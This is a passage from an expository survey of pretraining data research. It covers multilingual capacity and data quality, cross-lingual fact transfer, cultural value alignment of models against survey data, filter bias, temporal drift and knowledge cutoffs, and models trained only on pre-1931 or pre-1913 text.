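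More capacity also weakens the curse. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200. They matched the number of tokens per language, so the original 12 lost no text, and varied the number of experts in the network. The models used 93 million to 590 million parameters for each token.

| Number of experts | Average extra loss on the original 12 languages |
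|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With 32 experts, the penalty fell by 83%. In repeat runs at one model size, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%. Early in training, the largest models did better with 200 languages than with 12, and the penalty appeared only later. This fits the idea that languages start to compete when a model runs short of capacity.

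The averages hide much variation between languages. In another comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. Restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the computation, but 32 of them still had higher loss than before. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the computation. A developer who reports only an average could therefore claim to have overcome the curse of multilinguality even though the model is worse in most of the original languages.

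Capacity also matters in later training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) trained existing models to solve mathematics problems and call software tools. Adding languages generally improved performance or left it unchanged, except in the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

*ÜberWeb* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, attributes the curse to poor data instead. The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving the English text raised scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to the starting score. Improving the text in the other language as well raised the gain to 16.9%. Better non-English text also raised English scores slightly, by 1.2%. These results are useful for choosing data, but they do not show that poor data alone causes the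 curse, because each model learned only two languages and the experiment did not test what happens as that number grows.

### What is wrong with the text in small languages?

Small languages suffer from mistakes that hardly matter in English. One is labelling text as the wrong language, which FineWeb2 had to correct. When most of the text labelled as a small language is really in a larger, similar one, a developer who upsamples it mostly repeats text in the larger language.

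Machine translation is a second source of poor text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They checked the 300 most common web domains for each language and blocked, by address, the sites full of low-quality machine translation. A language detector cannot catch such pages, because the text is in Latvian or Estonian, however clumsy. A model trained on them also learns the translation errors.

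The team's corpus contained about 397 billion unique tokens of English but only around 10 million of Latgalian, a language of eastern Latvia. The team repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times, and began and ended training with roughly equal shares for each language. The model scored 99.0% on a grammar test, compared with at most 96.7% for three other models of similar size. On a translated test of school and university knowledge, it scored 59.9%, nearly ten points behind the best of the three. Grammar is apparently easier to learn than facts from a modest amount of clean text. But the models also differed in tokenizer, corpus and length of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the equal shares.

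Filters designed for English can make the shortage worse. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) reports that C4's rules reject lines that lack English closing punctuation, and that another widely used set of rules requires common English words. Informal Arabic text often has no closing punctuation, so a rule meant to remove fragments would also remove ordinary writing.

Alrashed and Orabona suggest using duplication to judge quality. Several research groups have built Arabic corpora from the web, and more than 40% of the tokens across the major ones are duplicates. Alrashed and Orabona selected only pages that at least two groups had independently kept, much as a majority vote filters out individual errors. A model trained on those pages scored 0.161 on their tests, against 0.154 for a model trained on the best single corpus. In Turkish, the gain over FineWeb2 was 5.5%. But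 the best single Arabic corpus consisted mostly of pages the other groups had missed, so a page that only one group kept may still be good.

Another option is to apply the English idea of quality to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains multilingual filters from existing English ones without new human ratings. Models trained on the selected text performed about as well as those trained with existing filters. *ÜberWeb* reports that filters built separately for each language work best, but building them takes expertise and text that many small languages lack.

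Language filters make mistakes in the other direction too, leaving foreign text in "English" corpora. If one in a thousand of the web pages in Dolma 3's final mixture were foreign pages that its English filter missed, the corpus would contain about three million of them, more than most languages have in FineWeb2. Pages can also mix languages, as when an English article quotes a Spanish song. An "English-only" model may therefore have seen some Spanish, so its ability to read Spanish is weak evidence that it learned this from English alone.

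### Can a model use a fact it learned in another language?

A lower loss in Arabic does not mean that a model can answer in Arabic with what it read in English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with 2,048 invented facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Because the facts were fictional, the team controlled exactly how often a model met each one. Documents about a fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. The team then fitted the equation

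accuracy in language A = α + β_A × exposures in A + β_B × exposures in B

and took β_B/β_A as the value of a foreign exposure. At 100%, reading a fact in Arabic would help with English questions as much as reading it in English.

The average over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters, which means that about a hundred documents in one language were worth one in the other for learning facts. The average was 1.9% for English and Russian, and it rose to 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet the small bilingual model predicted text slightly better than models trained on either half of the corpus alone, so the languages helped each other with something other than facts.

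To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues removed every difference between the languages except the tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English, each with its own set of token numbers, so the word "bicycle" had unrelated numbers in the two copies. Grammar, vocabulary and spelling were identical, but the model still did not transfer facts from one copy to the other. The score was −2.6%, which is effectively zero given the measurement noise, and a larger model did no better.

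The team also made the two copies of a word share part of the list of numbers that represents each copy. The score was 8.6% when the copies shared 20% of the list and 82.7% when they shared 50%. When the copies started with identical lists that were free to change, the score was 78.6%, because some of the lists became different during training.

The team then applied the idea to real languages by replacing each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary, while keeping the Arabic grammar and word order. This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same method raised the Russian score from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave no benefit (−0.3%), and a shuffled dictionary gave only 3.0%, so the shared tokens have to mean the same thing in both languages to help. This may partly explain the advantage of a shared script in *ATLAS*, since many languages with the same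 alphabet also share words. Even with the dictionary, most of the barrier remained, and the Arabic text took up about 30% more tokens.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with real facts. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on Persian. In one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, such as Albert Einstein, so anything this model knew about those subjects in Persian had to come from English. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were deliberately plausible.

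| Training | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| English, then Persian without the test subjects | 32.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% |
| English, then Persian without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

The English data produced roughly a third of the improvement that the full Persian corpus did. The last row shows that accuracy fell because the facts were missing, not because the model had less Persian to train on. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left accuracy at 40.0%, probably because the model could still connect the two across neighbouring sentences.

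Facts transferred more often when their subjects were common in English. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English corpus, the model performed about as well as the English-only model. Of the facts it answered correctly in English, it also answered 41.5% correctly in Persian when the subject was world-famous, but only 25.0% when the subject was Persian. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, while the typical world-famous subject appeared 196,000 times. English text is therefore least useful for the local knowledge that Persian speakers may want most. This imbalance also extends to values and customs.

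Larger models still have this problem. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested modern models that reason before answering on questions about local knowledge from around the world. A difference in script predicted failure better than a difference in language or language family. Supplying the key names in the original language helped most when the scripts differed. Where this helped, the model must have already stored the fact but failed to connect the two spellings of the name. Bandarkar and colleagues closed part of the gap by training two models to reason about alternative spellings.

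Better recall helps only with facts that a model has stored and can access. For other facts, a developer can add translated text to the training data. In the *ÜberWeb* experiments, adding translations of randomly chosen English pages barely helped, while translations of high-quality pages raised scores by 5.1% over the uncurated baseline. Translation cannot supply what English writers never covered, and when sources in two languages disagree, a model may still answer differently in each language, including on politics.

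## Whose culture do a model's answers reflect?

People who share a language often disagree about religion, marriage or how far to trust the police. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label documents in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, by the places they describe. Among Spanish-language documents with cultural content, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, even though Mexico has more than twice as many people. Among Portuguese-language documents with cultural content, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. A model that learns Portuguese from this corpus will learn much more about customs in Brazil than in Portugal, even if the person using it lives in Lisbon.

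Fluency doesn't guarantee local knowledge either. Sahu and colleagues cite earlier work by Rystrøm and colleagues that found no correlation between a model's language skills and its cultural fit. In Sahu and colleagues' own tests, Tiny Aya Global, a small model built for 67 languages, scored 71% on NormAd, which tests knowledge of social norms, but only 33% on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge from different countries. A model may write good Amharic without knowing what Ethiopians eat for breakfast, because models carry over only some of what they learn in one language to another, and local facts less often than world-famous ones.

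### Comparing a model with a country

Most researchers measure values with the World Values Survey, which interviews samples of the general population around the world in their own languages. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021 and had 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). Researchers ask a model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from those of each country's respondents.

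Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of these questions to four models. Suppose that 40% of a country's respondents strongly agree with a statement, 35% agree, 15% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. The method spaces the four answers evenly from 0 to 1, so neighbouring answers are 1/3 apart. If the model answers "disagree", its average distance from the respondents is

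0.40 × 2/3 + 0.35 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.42.

If the model switches to "agree" when the prompt names the country, the distance falls to

0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.10 × 2/3 = 0.25.

The improvement is 0.17. No single answer could get closer than 0.25, because the respondents disagree with one another.

These percentages are invented, but the real calculation works the same way and averages over all the questions and 13 country-language pairs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered in English with no country named, its average distance was 0.343. Asking it in the local language how someone from the country would answer reduced the distance by about a fifth, to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable.

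### Which countries are the answers closest to?

Early studies found a Western, and often American, slant. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which plots answers to ten survey questions on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and personal freedom. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

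In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated this with twelve models, including some developed in China and one aimed at Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including all four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used a different questionnaire and found that the United States was the closest match among 20 countries.

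The slant also appears when models give advice, which people request far more often than survey answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that leading models systematically favoured individualist values when advising users from collectivist societies.

### Does it help to change the language or name the country?

Wedgwood and colleagues asked each question in four ways: in the local language alone, with a statement that the user comes from the country, with an instruction to answer as if from the country, and as a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each version brought the model to the survey, compared with its plain English answer. Negative numbers mean it moved further away.

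| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language barely affected three models and made Qwen worse. Naming the country usually helped, especially when the team asked for a prediction. Gemini's top score is less impressive because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of those questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

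*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had concluded instead that the language of a question can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. The two studies used different models and selections of questions, which may explain the conflict. But when many countries share a language, it is weak evidence of which country the user means.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models' answers with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When an English prompt named one of the 14 Arabic-speaking countries, the models gave the same answer for all 14 on 46.5% of questions. With Arabic prompts that also named the country, the figure rose to 66.5%. Iraq and Sudan received nearly identical answers. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish also made nearly every model less accurate, though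 this may partly reflect weaker command of those languages.

Naming a country works best where the differences between countries are large and well known. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, all four models improved most on religion. They did worse on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than Indian respondents reported and missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States barely improved for any model, probably because the English answers given without a country named needed only small, selective changes.

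A model can match a country's average answer and still stereotype its people. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models how an average person from a country would answer, the models came closer to the country's mean but also concentrated their probabilities more tightly around it. The mismatch with the full spread of human answers rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.451 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. A model used this way to stand in for Egyptians would understate how much they disagree with one another.

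Models built for one region do not clearly predict local answers better than general models. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi, and none did as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais moved away from the Arabic-speaking respondents by 0.022 on average. But these regional models are much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regional training data.

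### How reliable are these measurements?

A model's survey answers can change with the wording of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this for each model and question with the ratio

(spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models.

A value above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is as far apart as some countries are. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable changed in 25 of 29 rewordings.

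This instability makes rankings of models by cultural position unreliable and casts doubt on the smallest differences in the table above. It weakens the general finding less, because all ten models were on the same side of the map. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have favoured Western answers.

Another problem is that some models refuse to answer certain questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT did not answer the one on national pride. Such questions separate countries most sharply, so leaving them out removes much of what the map measures.

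*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that value surveys assume people's stated values are consistent with their behavior, whereas a language model has no consistent persona. A survey therefore records how a model tends to answer a certain kind of question, and the model may write something quite different in a story or a business plan.

### Who writes the text, and who is described by outsiders?

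The simplest explanation for the slant is that Westerners wrote most of the English text on the web, but Sahu and colleagues' labels are only loosely consistent with this. Of the English documents with cultural content, 18% were about the United States, 8% about India and 4% about the United Kingdom. India was the most common location across all the languages in their sample, probably in part because India has many languages and they took equal numbers of documents from each language other than English.

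The labels record which place a document describes, not who wrote it. An English page about an Ethiopian festival could come from a newspaper in Addis Ababa or from a foreign tour operator. A model that learns mostly from the second kind will describe the festival as visitors see it. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites a finding that models often attach the word "traditional" to non-Western cultures and rarely to Western ones. This suggests an outsider's view, because people seldom use the word for their own everyday lives. But nobody has traced the pattern to particular documents, so this explanation remains a guess.

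### Whom do the filters remove?

Developers also change who appears in a corpus when they clean it. The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the result in 2021 and found fewer of the terms that refer to groups vulnerable to discrimination. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) cites the list as an example of methods that may be biased against language by and about marginalised groups. A word list ignores context, so discarding pages that contain "sex" or "nude" removes advice on sexual health along with pornography.

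Desai and colleagues report that quality filters that favour text resembling Wikipedia select against writing from "poorer, less educated, rural areas".

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on the same text in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, presented at the AAAI conference. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl, matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" group combines people from formerly colonised countries with minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

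| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women than of men, partly because they target sexual content. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The quality filters removed far more text overall, and more mentions of men than of women. They did little to make the corpus safer, since the Wikipedia filter kept over 90% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful.

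Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically increase the underrepresentation of women, but their counts suggest that the effect on the whole corpus is small. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter. The post-colonial share stayed close to 16% under all four filters. Most of the imbalance therefore predated the filtering and came from either the web text or the database, which contains more men and more Westerners. The study also counts mentions of people well known enough to be in the database rather than authors, so it cannot show whether filters remove writing by poor or rural people.

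### Does the slant come from the corpus or from post-training?

Post-training could give a model Western values regardless of what its pretraining corpus contains. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of the CulturaX documents they sampled, but in only 12% of the prompts in an instruction dataset used to train Olmo 3 and under 1% of a set of reasoning problems. These figures are rough because human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

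Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the corpus alone explains the slant, since the answers of Qwen models, which were trained on a lot of Chinese text, also reflect self-expressive values. But the Chinese and Western models differ in post-training as well as in corpus. A controlled test would train identical models on corpora from different cultures and then give them the same post-training. None of these studies did that, although several changed one training stage or compared a model before and after it.

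Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, gave the same pretrained models different post-training data. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to answer neutrally. Training a small Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values.

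Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority group more strongly than its share of the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect. If national groups behave the same way, a modest American majority among the people who write post-training examples could produce a strongly American assistant.

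Pretraining still influences the finished model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already distinguish several kinds of moral concern before post-training, which only adjusts these distinctions. Zahraei and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three stages of post-training. Its refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36%, but the answers it gave became no less accurate.

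When the models in that study refused a question, the team checked the probabilities the models had given to the permitted answers. These probabilities were slightly closer to the survey averages than the answers models gave freely, so post-training seems to hide some cultural knowledge without erasing it. However, the difference in averages disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions. On gender equality, the models answered readily but were often far from local opinion. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would correct this.

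*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes closest to testing both stages, though it studied compassion for animals rather than culture. Models first learned this value in midtraining, then went through different kinds of post-training. Training on helpful conversations weakened the value, while training on code preserved it. How much of a corpus's values a model keeps may therefore depend on what developers teach it next.

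Post-training is less effective at supplying missing knowledge. Sahu and colleagues added labels for culture, place and subject to their post-training examples, which raised a small model's score on social norms from 65.4% to 73.4%, but its score on everyday local knowledge fell by one point.

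## What does a model make of text from different periods?

Customs and facts change over time as well as between countries. James Borrego coached the Charlotte Hornets, an American basketball team, in 2019, and Charles Lee coached them in 2024. A web corpus contains pages that name each man as the coach, often without a date. When a question doesn't mention a year either, a model tends to favor the older fact, because people have had longer to write about it and crawlers more chances to copy it.

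### How much does web text change from year to year?

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, traced three filtered web corpora year by year from 2013. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics moved steadily away from the first year's. Different years of one corpus could differ about as much as two separate corpora. Some of the change comes from the crawler rather than the web itself. The sharpest shift was in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites.

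The team then trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is that model's loss and L(t, t) is the loss of the model trained on the test year itself. The subtraction allows for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. Excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the two years. It was larger when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer, as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* had also found in 2023. A likely reason is that later pages still discuss earlier events, while earlier pages cannot mention later ones. People always use a model after its training data ends, so they get the worse of the two directions.

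Averaging a model's test scores over many years hides how they change from year to year. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and tried to predict each model's score for the following year. Predictions based on only the latest year's score had about a third less error than those based on the average of all earlier years.

### Why can a model be out of date before its cutoff?

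Developers usually state a single knowledge cutoff for a model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a separate effective cutoff for each source as the date of the version that best matches the model. For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

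Models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, matched versions from mid-2019, although its corpus included a complete Wikipedia from March 2023. When the team searched that corpus for text resembling the articles, more than 80% of what they found came from versions before 2023. Most of it was in the web crawls, which pick up old pages that are still online and sites that republish Wikipedia. Another model, Falcon-RW, matched articles from around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

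Removing duplicates should help, but two copies that differ only in their citation numbers or spacing can be counted as separate documents. Deduplication can also make a model more out of date. The Pile gives its copy of Wikipedia triple weight by design. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, matched older articles than one trained on the original.

The problem mainly affects pages that people keep revising. Newspaper articles seldom change after publication, and the method gave a cutoff close to the stated one for *New York Times* articles. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and receives the rules of 2022.

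A newer method uses grammar instead of facts. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next verb. They took the implied current year to be the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more likely than "was" and "were". In 13 pretrained models, this year was on average 10 months from the end of the training data, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method.

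That gap exists at least partly because the two methods measure different things. The training data of OLMo2-7B, for instance, ends in December 2023. The model's verb tenses imply that the current year is 2024, but much of its reference knowledge is five years older, since the Wikipedia articles it predicts best are from September 2018.

Telling a model the date only partly corrects this. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant. When asked for the current year, the models gave the target year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time.

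### Does it help to train a model in date order?

Developers normally shuffle a corpus, so a page from 2014 may follow one from 2023. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues compared this with training in date order in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (2026). They trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each, one on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024 and the other on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in sequence. They tested the models on more than 7,000 questions, such as who coached the Hornets in a given year, and took many of the wrong answer options from neighbouring years.

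The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020. On facts from 2024 it did close to guessing, even though its corpus included pages from that year. The ordered model was much better on recent facts and worse on old ones. Both models had similar final scores on general tests of language and knowledge. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 also did worse on recent years. Larger models in the same family scored higher across all years but showed the same decline.

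The comparison is not quite even, because the ordered model also learned from 2025 crawls, which contain facts about 2024. But the team saved a copy of the ordered model after each year of data, and every copy did best on the year just before its data ended, so the order must matter too. The final ordered model's newer knowledge is still patchy, and when given two possible answers about 2024, it chose the right one about 58% of the time.

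To find out why order has this effect, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained models on biographies of 25,000 invented people who changed jobs, cities and fields of study between 2000 and 2024. A model trained on the records in date order answered well about the latest period but poorly about earlier ones, even when every record stated its year. A model trained on the same records in shuffled order did well on all periods.

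The difference arises because the year helps with prediction more in a shuffled corpus than in one read in date order. Suppose the earlier half of a person's records name one employer and the later half name another. In a shuffled corpus, a model that ignores the year can do no better than even odds, a loss of 1 bit per record, while a model that uses the year has no loss. In date order, almost any stretch of training contains only one of the employers. Ignoring the year then adds almost no loss, so training does little to teach the model to connect employers with dates.

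Forgetting also makes a model easier to update. Models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a corrected fact or a new person. When Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and kept only the recent ones in order, the model retained the history and still took less training to update.

Forgetting older text is a more serious problem when models train on real web pages. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 web crawls from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time. Models that received only the new month's pages became significantly worse at predicting older ones. Models trained on a mix of old and new pages each month, with a gradually lowered learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Including old pages improved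 results on mathematics and on NumPy, a stable programming library, but worsened them on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and on PyTorch, a fast-changing library.

Attaching a date to each training text gives a model another way to separate old facts from new. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reported that models trained on dated text could learn new data in a thirtieth of the steps needed for retraining, without losing older knowledge. Models also carry some trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, and a probe of its internal activity could then distinguish early sets from late ones with about 90% accuracy. Ordinary training shuffles the texts, however, so the order in which a model is trained on them is unrelated to when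 they were written.

### What can a model learn from old text alone?

Any fact or opinion in an ordinary model could come from any year its corpus covers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on only old documents.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on modern web pages from FineWeb.

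Talkie's modern twin did better on standard tests overall. Removing the questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, so about half of it came from testing talkie on things it had never read about. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers, so a model can evidently learn these skills without the web or anything else written since 1930.

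Levine and colleagues also tested whether such models could learn programming, which did not exist in 1930, from a few examples in the prompt. They compared old-text and modern models in pairs of increasing scale, using randomly chosen Python functions as the examples and allowing 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a standard test. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly with scale. The old-text models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The team takes this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be a lucky guess.

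### How surprising are later events?

If a model's corpus contains no text from after its cutoff, the model should be worse at predicting descriptions of later events. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Its loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, extended this to a comparison of several models. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and put each description, followed by its year, into the same short prompt. They scored each event by the model's loss on those words in bits per byte, so a higher score means a more surprising event. The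 table compares each model's average scores for events before and after its cutoff. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on text from before 1900.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

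The historical models' scores rise around their cutoffs when plotted by decade. Llama's scores stay almost flat and fall slightly towards the present, so recent events are not inherently harder to predict. Llama's average also rises after its cutoff, although only 38 events fall in that period.

The rise in the historical models begins shortly before their cutoffs. One plausible reason is that a corpus ending in 1913 contains few accounts of 1912, just as modern corpora contain relatively little about their final year. The score also reflects vocabulary. A model with a 1913 cutoff would assign a low probability to a sentence about television even if the event it described were easy to foresee.

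Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under strict marking, an answer had to give the right year and add some correct detail. The chat version of talkie met this standard for 34.5% of events from before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. No model met it for more than 0.1% of later events. But a model that recalls so few events from its own period could have read a good deal about later ones without the test revealing it.

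### How does later text get into an old corpus?

Temporal leakage is the presence of later information in a corpus meant to end at a given date. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. It also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

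Later text can enter a historical corpus through new editions, since a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, or through wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to serials, for which the catalogue sometimes records the year the series began instead of the year a volume was published. A government series on mineral resources that started in 1882 included a volume describing the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789, probably exposed an early version of TypewriterLM to the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

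Models with more recent cutoffs have the same problem. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) also identifies inaccurate publication dates as a source of error. To check for leaks, the paper gives a model a list of US presidents in order and tests whether it can name the next one after its cutoff.

### What else differs between old and modern text?

The comparison between talkie and its twin holds the model's design and computation fixed, so the gap must come from the text, but the two corpora differ in more than their dates. All of talkie's text had to be transcribed from physical documents, usually by scanning software that makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary scans of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about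 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Old patents, newspapers and court decisions also cover different subjects from modern web pages, and Levine and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the remaining gap. They have not separated the effect of subject matter from the effect of the scans, so the gap is poor evidence that writing from before 1931 is inherently worse training material.

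The style of the tests also favours modern models. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity. Removing items with modern subjects made little difference, but rewriting the rest in an old style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth", had a larger effect.

| Model | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in an old style |
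|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
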